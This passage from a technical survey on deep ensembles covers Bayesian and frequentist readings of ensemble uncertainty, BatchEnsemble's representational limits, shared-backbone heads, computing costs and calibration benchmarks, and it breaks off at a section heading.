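$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \theta_k).$$

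The approximation on the right uses K samples $\theta_k$ from the posterior. A deep ensemble computes the same kind of average, which suggests treating its members as rough posterior samples. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, defend this view on the grounds that many different networks usually fit the training data about equally well, and an ensemble includes several of them while ordinary training picks one. They add that an accurate average does not require true posterior samples. With few members, one network from each of several good regions can approximate the integral better than several networks from the same region.

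D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, argue that nothing guarantees that the members of a deep ensemble will differ or that the ensemble will converge to the posterior. Each member is trained independently towards high posterior probability, and differences between members depend only on the random starting weights, the noise from small batches and the number of local optima. They also cite work in which the test error of an ensemble approached that of a single network as the networks grew, because larger networks depend less on their starting weights.

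Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) make the objection precise in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. They prove that under idealized gradient descent, the probability that a member ends in a given local minimum equals the probability that its starting weights lie in that minimum's basin of attraction. If 70% of starting points lead to minimum A but the posterior puts 20% of its probability near A, about 70% of the members will end at A, and adding members will not correct the proportion. The theorem assumes a countable set of minima, which real networks typically do not have, but Wild and colleagues state that the dependence on the starting distribution remains.

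The proposed remedy is to make the members interact. D'Angelo and Fortuin add a repulsive term to each update, with step size $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \epsilon\left(\nabla_{\theta_k} \log p(\theta_k \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_k}\kappa(\theta_k,\theta_j)}{\sum_j \kappa(\theta_k,\theta_j)}\right).$$

The function $\kappa$ measures how similar two members are, so the second term pushes each member away from its neighbors. The ensemble then provably approaches the true posterior as K goes to infinity.

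Convergence guarantees have brought little improvement in practice. Wild and colleagues compared plain deep ensembles with versions that add noise, or noise and repulsion, on eight regression datasets, and no method was consistently best. The reason may be that a handful of members rarely settle in the same minimum when there are so many minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 local minima, 16 of 20 members ended alone in their minimum, and noise and repulsion hardly changed where members settled. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier work that ensembles with convergence guarantees do not beat plain ones.

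It is also unclear whether matching the posterior more closely would help. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the true posterior if run long enough. Deep ensembles generalized well even though their predictive distributions differed clearly from those of the sampled Bayesian networks, which generalized surprisingly poorly under distribution shift.

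In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue that deep ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior is learned from the data. If every member reaches the highest possible likelihood, and the prior puts all its probability on the K members' weights, 1/K each, then Bayes' rule multiplies all K probabilities by the same number. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and averaging predictions over it gives the ensemble's average. Such a prior also maximizes the marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for learning a prior. Wild and colleagues fix the prior in advance, so this result does not contradict theirs.

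However, the argument does not require ensemble members to differ. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network meets the same criterion, so K copies of that network would be just as Bayesian. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion does not identify which prior gives the best uncertainty estimates.

### Training randomness and the data sample

Frequentist statistics asks instead how much a fitted model would change with a new training sample of the same size. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* relates this variability to the mutual information between the label and the weights under the posterior. With $n$ training examples, it proves that the mutual information at a test input is approximately

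$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\frac{v_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the true probability of class $c$ and $v_c$ is the variance of the model's prediction for that class across training samples. This variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With two classes, the formula becomes $v/(2p(1-p))$. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.02, the mutual information is 0.0008 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0042 at $p = 0.95$. The same variability thus counts for more when the true answer is nearly certain.

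One cannot usually draw new training samples, but the bootstrap imitates them by giving each training example a random weight and fitting the model again. The paper proves that mutual information computed from such refits approaches the Bayesian value as $n$ grows. For a neural network, each refit also depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Write $p(D', s)$ for the prediction after training on reweighted data $D'$ with seed $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The bootstrap estimate then splits into two parts:

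$$I_{\text{boot}} = \underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{D',s}\,p\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{D'}H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s\,p\bigr)}_{\text{data sample}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\bigl[H(\mathbb{E}_s\,p) - \mathbb{E}_s H(p)\bigr]}_{\text{training randomness}}.$$

A deep ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the second part, but it uses the original data and has nothing that corresponds to the first part.

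The paper compares the parts using one ensemble trained on the original data and another trained on each of several reweighted versions. CIFAR-10, skin lesion images (ISIC) and news topics (AG News) each used 25 reweighted versions and 25 members per ensemble, for a total of 650 networks per task. ImageNet, with images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, used 10 of each. The ratios in the first two rows of the table are slopes of lines fitted across test inputs.

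| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | AG News | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sample part relative to training randomness | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Deep ensemble estimate relative to training randomness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation between deep ensemble estimate and training randomness | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Training randomness was the larger part in every task, and deep ensembles tracked it closely. The data sample mattered most for ISIC, which has only 900 training images. It made up roughly 40% of the total there, and a deep ensemble misses that share. Training randomness was still the larger part when the paper used ordinary resampling with replacement, although the CIFAR-10 ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24. The same was true with only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, where the ratio was 0.21 and the rank correlation fell to 0.79.

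The experiments give stronger support to the claim that deep ensembles capture training randomness than to the claim that this randomness is Bayesian epistemic uncertainty. The theorems assume that one setting of the weights is correct and that training finds it as the data grow. Under those assumptions, all seeds lead to practically the same model, so the part of the uncertainty due to training randomness becomes negligible. The theorems therefore justify the remaining part, which deep ensembles leave out. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

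The CIFAR-10 ratio may also be unusually low because the networks trained for only 15 passes over the data, and networks stopped that early probably vary more from seed to seed. The networks here averaged 83% accuracy, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues reached 94% with a ResNet-18 after 75 passes.

### What BatchEnsemble cannot represent

Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the sets of weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those a deep ensemble can reach. This means BatchEnsemble has zero probability of being able to represent K weight matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

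Two members of one layer are enough for a proof. Let their matrices be $A = W \circ (r_1 s_1^\top)$ and $B = W \circ (r_2 s_2^\top)$. For any two rows $i, i'$ and any two columns $j, j'$,

$$A_{ij}\,A_{i'j'}\,B_{ij'}\,B_{i'j} = A_{ij'}\,A_{i'j}\,B_{ij}\,B_{i'j'},$$

because both sides multiply the same four entries of $W$ by the same eight scaling factors. In a deep ensemble, the entries of $A$ and $B$ can take any values, so this polynomial equation is a real restriction. The solutions of such an equation have measure zero, just as a surface has no volume. Further members only add more equations.

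If no weight is zero, one can divide $A$ by $B$ entry by entry to get a matrix of ratios $Q$. The equation then says that every 2 × 2 determinant in $Q$ is zero, which means that $Q$ has rank one. For example, take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of $Q$ is $1 \cdot 4 - 2 \cdot 2 = 0$, and BatchEnsemble can represent the pair with $W = B$, $r_1 = s_1 = (1, 2)$ and $r_2 = s_2 = (1, 1)$. Now change the last entry of $A$ from 8 to 2:

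$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is now −3, so no choice of $W$ and scaling vectors gives this pair. Once three of the ratios are 1, 2 and 2, the fourth has to be 4.

Zamyatin and colleagues finish their proof by counting parameters, which works when K, $m$ and $n$ all exceed 3. The count fails for two members with 2 × 2 weight matrices, where BatchEnsemble has 12 parameters for 8 weights. Some of these parameters are redundant, since doubling $r_k$ and halving $s_k$ leaves the member's weights unchanged. Without this redundancy, a BatchEnsemble layer has $mn + (K-1)(m+n-1)$ degrees of freedom, or 7 in the 2 × 2 case. A 512 × 512 layer with K = 4 has 265,213 degrees of freedom, compared with 1,048,576 for a deep ensemble.

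The proof does not limit how much the members' functions can differ. Pairs of networks that share just one of a million weights also form a set of measure zero, yet the two networks in a pair could behave very differently. BatchEnsemble can represent any deep ensemble of sufficiently small networks. If the hidden units of each layer are divided into K groups, and each member sets the scaling factors of all groups but its own to zero, the members are K separate networks, each with 1/K of the width.

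Members with different weights can still compute the same function. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. In these networks, ignoring bias terms, doubling a hidden unit's output factor in $s_k$ and halving the matching input factor in the next layer's $r_k$ changes the weights but not the predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin note that large differences in weights can give a false sense of diversity in neural networks generally. Zamyatin and colleagues found nearly identical members in their experiments but left a theory connecting this to the rank-one constraint for future work.

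### Linear heads on frozen features

With linear heads on a frozen backbone, the limit comes from the training loss. Let $h_i$ be the backbone's features for training input $i$, with an extra entry of 1 to represent the bias. A head has a weight matrix $A$ with one row $a_c$ per class. Cross-entropy with weight decay of strength $\lambda > 0$ gives the objective

$$J(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_c e^{a_c \cdot h_i} - a_{y_i}\cdot h_i\Bigr] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|A\|^2.$$

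The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, the term subtracted from it is linear, and the weight-decay term is strictly convex. For any two heads $A$ and $B$, it follows that

$$J\Bigl(\frac{A+B}{2}\Bigr) \le \frac{J(A)+J(B)}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{8}\|A-B\|^2.$$

If $A$ and $B$ were two different minima, their midpoint would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. So there is only one minimum, and all heads reach it if training converges, whatever their starting weights.

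But convergence can be slow. For gradient descent on the whole dataset with a small enough step size $\eta$, the distance between two heads is generally guaranteed only to shrink by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, halving the distance can take about 69,000 steps. Differences last longest in feature directions that barely appear in the training data, so heads stopped early may still disagree on unusual inputs. But how much they disagree then depends on their starting weights and when training stops.

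In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) trained 32 linear heads on frozen features. The heads were nearly parallel on two image networks, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, compared with 0.73 on a third. They attribute this kind of similarity to gradients that the heads share through the backbone. But a frozen backbone receives no gradients, so a likelier explanation here is that the heads all minimize the same convex loss.

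Fully trained linear heads differ only if their objectives differ, and bootstrap weights give each head a different objective. The frequentist theorems fit linear heads much better than whole networks, because each weighted dataset has a single solution. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* illustrates the theorems with logistic regression, which is a linear head for two classes. In that illustration, 100 bootstrap fits and 100 posterior samples gave closely matching estimates of epistemic uncertainty. For linear heads, then, all the epistemic uncertainty that remains once the features are fixed comes from the data sample, and different seeds capture none of it.

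### Feature collapse

A second limit applies to heads of any kind. Write $h(x)$ for the backbone's features on input $x$ and $g_k$ for head $k$. If $h(x) = h(x')$, then

$$g_k(h(x)) = g_k(h(x')) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Heads that share a backbone cannot distinguish inputs with the same features. If the backbone reduces a pair of numbers to their sum, for example, every head receives 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). If an OOD input has the same features as a familiar input on which the heads agree, they also agree on the OOD input. Gillis and colleagues call this feature collapse and stress that diversity among the heads cannot undo it. Training for classification does not prevent it, because the loss only rewards features that help separate the trained classes.

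Two inputs may rarely have exactly equal features, but nearly equal features have a similar effect. If a head's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between features, its predictions on two inputs differ by at most $L\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|$. Some methods therefore constrain the backbone to keep distinct inputs apart. Gillis and colleagues limited how far each layer of a small CIFAR-10 network can stretch distances and also added skip connections. With both changes, AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.676 to 0.737 for linear heads with a penalty against parallel weights.

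### Nonlinear heads, separate teachers and joint training

A nonlinear hidden layer makes a head's objective non-convex, so different starting weights can, but need not, lead to different solutions even after full training. The ISIC ensemble described above is an example, with two-layer networks on fixed features as its members. Training randomness had more effect than the data sample there, although dropout and training for only 15 passes over the data may have contributed.

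When each head is distilled from its own teacher, as in Hydra, differences between heads no longer depend on their random starts. Even linear heads on frozen features then have different objectives, whose minima generally differ if the teachers disagree on the inputs used for distillation. But each head gives the same output for any two inputs with the same features, so the heads cannot match teachers that agree on one of those inputs and disagree on the other.

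Training the backbone together with linear heads makes the problem non-convex, so separate runs can end with different features. Within one run, heads with the same labels and weight decay still converge to the same weights, because only one set of head weights gives a zero gradient on the final features. Joint training can change which inputs share features, but the loss on the labels does not directly train the backbone to keep OOD inputs distinct.

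In all three cases, each head gives the same prediction for inputs with equal features. Splitting the network into heads at an earlier layer weakens this limit, because inputs whose features differ there may have equal features at a later layer. BatchEnsemble members scale their inputs differently from the first layer on, so they have no single shared set of features, and two inputs with equal features in one member can have different features in another.

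## Computing cost, memory and training time as the ensemble grows

As an ensemble grows, four quantities can increase at different rates: the number of stored parameters, the FLOPs per training step, the FLOPs per prediction, and the elapsed time. The number of FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions) is the same on any hardware, while elapsed time also depends on the machine. Reducing one of these quantities doesn't necessarily reduce the others. For example, BatchEnsemble avoids nearly all the extra storage of a deep ensemble but uses just as many FLOPs per prediction.

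### Cost formulas

Let $P$ be the number of parameters in one ordinary network and $F$ the FLOPs it needs for one input. A training step on a batch of $B$ inputs takes $\alpha BF$ FLOPs, where $\alpha$ covers the forward pass and the backward pass that computes the gradients. $\alpha$ is usually about 3, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. In a shared-backbone network, the backbone has $P_b$ parameters and needs $F_b$ FLOPs, and each head has $P_h$ parameters and needs $F_h$ FLOPs. For BatchEnsemble, $v$ is the number of entries in one member's vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ over all layers, and $\epsilon$ is the small relative increase in compute from scaling by these vectors.

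| Ensemble | Parameters stored | FLOPs per prediction | FLOPs per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | $P$ | $F$ | $\alpha BF$ |
| Deep ensemble | $KP$ | $KF$ | $\alpha BKF$ |
| BatchEnsemble, split batch | $P+Kv$ | $K(1+\epsilon)F$ | $\alpha B(1+\epsilon)F$ |
| BatchEnsemble, repeated batch | $P+Kv$ | $K(1+\epsilon)F$ | $\alpha BK(1+\epsilon)F$ |
| Last-layer ensemble or Hydra | $P_b+KP_h$ | $F_b+KF_h$ | $\alpha B(F_b+KF_h)$ |

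The last row leaves out the teachers that Hydra needs. The two BatchEnsemble rows differ only in training, where each input passes through one member if the batch is split among the members, and through all K if the batch is repeated.

*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for Hydra's training step. For BatchEnsemble it gives $\alpha B(1+\epsilon)F_b$, where the backbone is the whole shared network and $\epsilon$ is usually at most 0.05. Because this formula does not multiply the backbone cost by K, it is right when the batch is split among the members but too low by a factor of K when the batch is repeated for each member. It also doesn't apply to prediction, where every member has to process every input.

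The same paper describes a variant, Latent BatchEnsemble (LBE), that averages the members' rank-one matrices after training to produce one ordinary network. Park and colleagues note that this reduces the computation needed for prediction by a factor of K, which implies that BatchEnsemble itself needs K passes. The merged network makes only one prediction per input, so disagreement between members can no longer be measured.

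### One layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs

A 512 × 512 weight matrix has 262,144 entries. A deep ensemble with K = 4 stores four such matrices, or 1,048,576 weights. BatchEnsemble stores one matrix and four pairs of vectors with 512 entries each, for a total of 262,144 + 4 × 1,024 = 266,240 numbers.

BatchEnsemble needs slightly more multiplications than the deep ensemble to compute all four outputs for one input. In the deep ensemble, each member multiplies the input by its own matrix, which takes 4 × 262,144 = 1,048,576 multiplications in total. Each BatchEnsemble member scales the input (512 multiplications), applies the shared matrix (262,144) and scales the output (512), so four members need 4 × 263,168 = 1,052,672 multiplications.

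Although the members share a matrix, each needs a separate matrix product because each applies the matrix to a different vector. Member 1 computes $W^\top(x \circ r_1)$ and member 2 computes $W^\top(x \circ r_2)$, and neither product can be calculated from the other. If all members had the same $r$ in the first layer, they could share that layer's product. Their different output scalings would still give them different inputs to the second layer, so each would need its own products from there on.

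In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) counted the parameters in complete networks on CIFAR-10 and the multiply-adds (a multiplication and an addition counted together) needed for one prediction. Both ensembles have four members.

| Network | Parameters: single / BatchEnsemble / deep ensemble (millions) | Multiply-adds: single / BatchEnsemble / deep ensemble (billions) |
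|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 / 11.21 / 44.70 | 0.56 / 2.22 / 2.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 / 23.63 / 94.08 | 1.30 / 5.19 / 5.19 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 36.49 / 36.59 / 145.96 | 5.95 / 23.81 / 23.82 |

BatchEnsemble increases each network's parameter count by less than 0.5% but roughly quadruples the operations, because its forward pass processes a copy of the batch for each of the K members. Descriptions of the method can obscure this added computation. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, for example, explains that the K members can predict in parallel in one forward pass.

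The storage overhead depends on layer width. A 3 × 3 convolution with $C$ input and $C$ output channels has $9C^2$ weights, and K members add $2KC$ scaling factors, so the relative overhead is $2K/(9C)$. For K = 4, this is 5.6% with 16 channels and 0.17% with 512. The standard ResNet-32 has narrow layers, which explains part of the difference between the overheads above and the 10% that Wen and colleagues report for four members on ResNet-32.

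Storage stays low even for large K. In the 512 × 512 layer, the vectors of 256 members together contain as many numbers as the matrix. Wen and colleagues also used BatchEnsemble to learn 100 tasks in sequence, with one member per task, and the parameters of a ResNet-50 rose only from 25 to 30 million. Each input needed only the member for its own task, whereas an ensemble that averages 100 members gets the same storage saving but has to run all 100 for each input.

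### Why heads cost less

All the heads on a shared backbone take the same features as input, so the backbone runs only once. Suppose the 512 × 512 layer is the backbone, and each head is a linear layer that turns its 512 outputs into scores for ten classes. The backbone uses 262,144 multiplications and each head uses 5,120. With four heads the total is 282,624, about 6% more than with one head.

Training has the same advantage. The program adds the heads' gradients before the backward pass enters the backbone, so one backward pass through the backbone serves all heads. Freezing the backbone can reduce the computation further. If the training images do not change from one pass to the next, one can compute the features once for the whole dataset, store them, and train the heads without running the backbone again.

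If the layers after the split account for a share $h$ of a single network's cost, an ensemble of K members costs

$$1 + (K-1)h$$

times as much as that network. The formula applies to FLOPs and to parameters, though $h$ can be very different for the two. It also applies to networks that split earlier, and with $h = 1$ it gives the factor K of a deep ensemble.

For linear heads on ResNet-18 with ten classes, $h$ is about 0.00001 in FLOPs, and 100 heads add only about 0.1% to the computation for a prediction. Tran and colleagues used larger heads for Hydra on CIFAR-10. In a standard ResNet-20, the last residual block and the output layer account for about 12% of the multiplications and 28% of the weights. With their ensemble size of 50, the formula gives 6.7 times the multiplications and nearly 15 times the weights of one network, compared with 50 times for a deep ensemble.

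Even linear heads can take up a lot of storage when there are many classes. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so each head has about 2 million weights, or 8% of the network. Fifty heads would make the network almost five times as large while adding only about 2.5% to the arithmetic. With 50 members, BatchEnsemble would need less storage than these heads but far more arithmetic.

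### Working memory during training

Stored parameters take up only part of the memory that training uses. The backward pass also needs each layer's outputs, called activations, for every input in the batch. In image networks, activations often take more memory than the parameters.

When BatchEnsemble repeats the batch, it has to keep K sets of activations in memory at once. A deep ensemble can train its networks one after another, so it needs only the working memory of a single network, although the finished ensemble takes K times the storage. BatchEnsemble can therefore need more memory than a deep ensemble during training, but much less afterwards. If the copies of the batch do not fit, using a smaller batch or processing the copies in turn reduces memory use but loses some of the parallel speed. Laurent and colleagues had to reduce the batch size for this reason when they trained Masksembles,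 a related method whose code also repeats the batch, on their largest ImageNet network.

A shared-backbone ensemble keeps one set of backbone activations plus those of the heads, which are small if the heads are linear.

### Elapsed time and spare hardware capacity

A graphics processor (GPU) does many operations at once. A small batch may leave part of it idle, so that a larger batch takes hardly any longer. Once the GPU is fully occupied, time grows in proportion to the work.

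$T(R)$ is the time one network takes to process $R$ inputs together. For a batch of $B$ inputs, a deep ensemble that runs its $K$ members one after another takes $K\,T(B)$, while BatchEnsemble with a repeated batch takes about $T(KB)$. If a GPU takes 10 milliseconds for any batch of up to 256 images, and proportionally longer for larger ones, the times for $K = 4$ are as follows.

| Batch size | Single network | Deep ensemble, one member at a time | BatchEnsemble, repeated batch |
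|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 ms | 40 ms | 10 ms |
| 128 | 10 ms | 40 ms | 20 ms |
| 256 | 10 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |

BatchEnsemble does four times as much computation as a single network in every row, and the speedup comes entirely from hardware capacity that the single network leaves unused. A robot that classifies one camera image at a time may therefore get four predictions in little more than the time of one, while a data centre that processes millions of images in full batches would save almost no time.

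Wen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that BatchEnsemble has "almost no additional computational overhead" because the scaling takes little compute compared with matrix multiplication. This assumes that the hardware can make full use of large batches, a condition they state. They report a threefold speedup over a deep ensemble at test time with K = 4. If the deep ensemble takes four times as long as one network, BatchEnsemble takes about 1.3 times as long as one network, a modest overhead of about a third.

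Wen and colleagues describe a dropout ensemble that takes eight passes through one network as eight times more demanding at test time than a four-member BatchEnsemble. The dropout ensemble needs only about twice as many FLOPs, because BatchEnsemble itself takes four passes.

Zamyatin and colleagues measured training time when the GPU had little spare capacity. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes over the data, in batches of 128 images on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 GPU. A single network took 15 minutes, a deep ensemble of four took 1 hour 15 minutes, and a four-member BatchEnsemble with a repeated batch took 1 hour 1 minute. These times include evaluation on the validation and test sets.

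BatchEnsemble was about 19% faster than the deep ensemble but took four times as long as the single network. The 19% may overstate the saving, because four separate 15-minute runs would take an hour, and the deep ensemble's extra 15 minutes must come from something other than the networks' arithmetic. BatchEnsemble's time is almost exactly what one would expect if 128 images already kept the GPU busy.

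A split batch would have been much faster. Each step would process 128 rows instead of 512, so 75 passes should take little more than 15 minutes, or about 23 minutes with the 50% longer training that Wen and colleagues used. But the split saves time by giving each member less training. In Wen and colleagues' schedule, the four members together make 375 passes over the data, compared with 1,000 for four separate networks. Enlarging the batch to make up the difference brings the total back to 1,000 passes, and any time saved again depends on spare capacity.

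The 2020 claim therefore holds for storage and for the compute per training step when the batch is split. It holds for prediction time only if the hardware has room for K copies of the batch, and it never holds for FLOPs per prediction.

Training time also depends on the number of steps. When Wen and colleagues added BatchEnsemble with K = 4 to the attention layers of a large translation model, the model reached a target validation score on English–German about 1.5 times as fast as the single model. Faster learning can offset the extra computation per step, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

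Deep ensembles can also use spare capacity. Training all K members at once on K machines takes about as long as training one network. The members can also share one GPU. Laurent and colleagues run several separate networks in a single pass using grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into blocks that do not exchange information. They found that the hardware did not yet run these layers as fast as the operation count would allow. Still, comparing a weight-sharing method with a deep ensemble that runs one member at a time partly measures the benefit of parallel execution, which does not require shared weights.

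### Heads that need separate gradients

Extra heads add little compute only when they can all share one forward and one backward pass through the backbone. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) examine a case that needs more passes. They use "shallow ensemble" to mean a last-layer ensemble. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms, and simulations use the predicted forces to move the atoms.

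Head $k$ computes the energy $E_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x)$ from the backbone's features $h(x)$, where $x$ stands for the positions of the atoms. The force is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to those positions:

$$f_k(x) = -\nabla_x E_k(x) = -J(x)^\top w_k,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features. The average force needs only one backward pass, because one can average the weights $w_k$ first. The spread of the forces needs every $f_k$ separately, and each of these takes its own backward pass through the backbone. Schäfer and colleagues accordingly put the cost of energy uncertainty at about that of a single network, for training and for prediction, and the cost of force uncertainty at K times as much.

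They timed training on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, using an ionic liquid dataset with 300 atoms per structure and ensembles of 4 to 96 members. The loss included the uncertainty of both energies and forces. For the smallest of three architectures, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 2.7 times as long with 32 members as with a single network. The ratio was 6.9 for the second architecture and 17 for the most demanding. Small ensembles of the smallest architecture did not fully use the GPU, but its epoch times grew linearly from eight members upwards.

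All three factors are well below 32, partly because of spare capacity and partly because the heads still share the forward pass. But they are much higher than one would expect, given that last-layer ensembles are usually described as adding almost no overhead. When the loss included the uncertainty of the energies alone, training needed about the same resources as for a single network, and there was practically no limit on the number of heads.

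Schäfer and colleagues reduce training time by first training with the faster loss, which treats only the energy as uncertain, and then briefly fine-tuning the whole network with the slower one. Training from scratch could last up to 4,000 epochs and fine-tuning up to 200. If both ran to their limits and a slower epoch took 17 times as long as a faster one, the two stages would take 4,000 + 200 × 17 = 7,400 units of time instead of 4,000 × 17 = 68,000, a saving of 89%. The measured savings varied with the architecture and the size of the structures. With the smallest architecture, the two stages saved almost 90% on the ionic liquid but nothing on a molecule of 42 atoms. The largest saving in their experiments was 96%.

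Similarly, a simulation needs the average force at every step during prediction, but the spread only at steps where it is recorded. With K = 32 and one recorded step in every 100, the average number of backward passes per step is (99 + 32)/100 = 1.31. Their software uses this shortcut, but it does not help in training with the full loss, which requires the spread at every step.

### The cost of Hydra's teachers

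Hydra's total training cost is always higher than that of the deep ensemble it copies. It includes the training of K teachers, the training of the student, and the teachers' predictions on the distillation data. If $F_t$ is the cost of one teacher's forward pass and the teachers predict during distillation, a training step costs

$$\alpha B(F_b + KF_h) + BKF_t.$$

Storing the teachers' predictions in advance removes the last term from each step. This works only if the student gets the same images in every pass, but image training usually crops or flips them differently each time.

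Park and colleagues timed several ways of compressing a four-member ensemble. The students were smaller than the teachers, and Hydra had linear heads. They averaged the times over four runs on the same hardware.

| Model | CIFAR-10: parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10: hours | CIFAR-100: parameters (millions) | CIFAR-100: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 1.48 | 10.2 | 23.49 | 17.4 |
| Four separate small students | 0.70 | 4.6 | 1.50 | 12.5 |
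| Hydra | 0.18 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 10.3 |
| LBE | 0.18 | 6.5 | 0.38 | 21.5 |

If the students' times exclude training the teachers, as the short times for CIFAR-10 imply, Hydra took 13.3 hours in total on CIFAR-10, 30% more than the teachers alone, and 27.7 hours on CIFAR-100, 59% more.

Hydra also saved less training time over four separate students than its shared backbone would suggest. It took 67% of their training time on CIFAR-10 and 82% on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that all the students need the teachers' predictions, which take the same time to compute whatever the student architecture. These predictions probably took up more of the total time on CIFAR-100, where the teachers had about 16 times as many parameters as the separate students, compared with twice as many on CIFAR-10.

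LBE took about 2.1 times as long to train as Hydra on both datasets. It also took longer than four separate students, although it had only about a quarter of their parameters. Park and colleagues attribute the longer training to the overhead $\epsilon$, which applies to the whole backbone, but an overhead of at most 5% cannot double the training time. Repeating the batch could double it if the small students left some of the GPU idle, and so could other steps specific to LBE's training. The timings therefore do not show how much of the difference comes from the BatchEnsemble layers.

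Hydra makes up for its extra training compute only by using less compute per prediction. Suppose K = 4, the student's backbone is as large as one teacher, and the heads add almost no compute. With $\alpha = 3$, distillation for 200 passes over 50,000 images takes as much compute as 30 million forward passes through one network. Each later prediction takes one forward pass instead of four, so Hydra's total compute equals the deep ensemble's after 10 million predictions. If the teachers also label new versions of the images in every pass, distillation takes another 40 million forward passes, and the totals become equal after about 23 million predictions.

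A last-layer ensemble trained directly from the labels avoids the extra computation of training teachers. Hydra's storage saving doesn't depend on the number of predictions, because one can delete the teachers once distillation ends.

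## Benchmarks on image classification

Sharing weights is worthwhile only if the ensemble keeps most of a deep ensemble's advantage over a single network. Published results differ on how much of that advantage BatchEnsemble keeps. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, it achieved 95% of the deep ensemble's improvement in expected calibration error (ECE), and in another, 7%.

### Deep ensembles under increasing corruption

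Ovadia and colleagues ran their benchmark in 2019, a year before BatchEnsemble appeared, and later studies of more efficient ensembles reused its tests. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity). Their deep ensembles had ten members. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 versions.

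| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile / median / upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile / median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Dropout during prediction | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 |
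| Deep ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

The deep ensemble was better calibrated than dropout in the hardest cases. At the lower quartile, dropout had a lower ECE on both datasets. At the upper quartile, the deep ensemble's ECE was less than two thirds of dropout's on CIFAR-10 and about half on ImageNet. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, however, the deep ensemble's confidence and accuracy still differed by more than 11 percentage points on average.

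Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the deep ensemble's advantage is unlikely to come from its extra parameters alone. On CIFAR-10, results kept improving as ensembles grew to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain.

Dropout before the last layer resembles a last-layer ensemble in that all its predictions start from the same features. It was slightly worse calibrated than a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 and somewhat better on ImageNet. The deep ensemble did much better than dropout on both. These results are only indirect evidence about last-layer ensembles, because dropout removes features at random and does not train separate heads.

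Deep ensembles made high-entropy predictions on out-of-distribution images from SVHN, but a single network with temperature scaling produced even higher entropy. High uncertainty on unfamiliar images therefore does not require an ensemble.

### BatchEnsemble in the 2020 experiments

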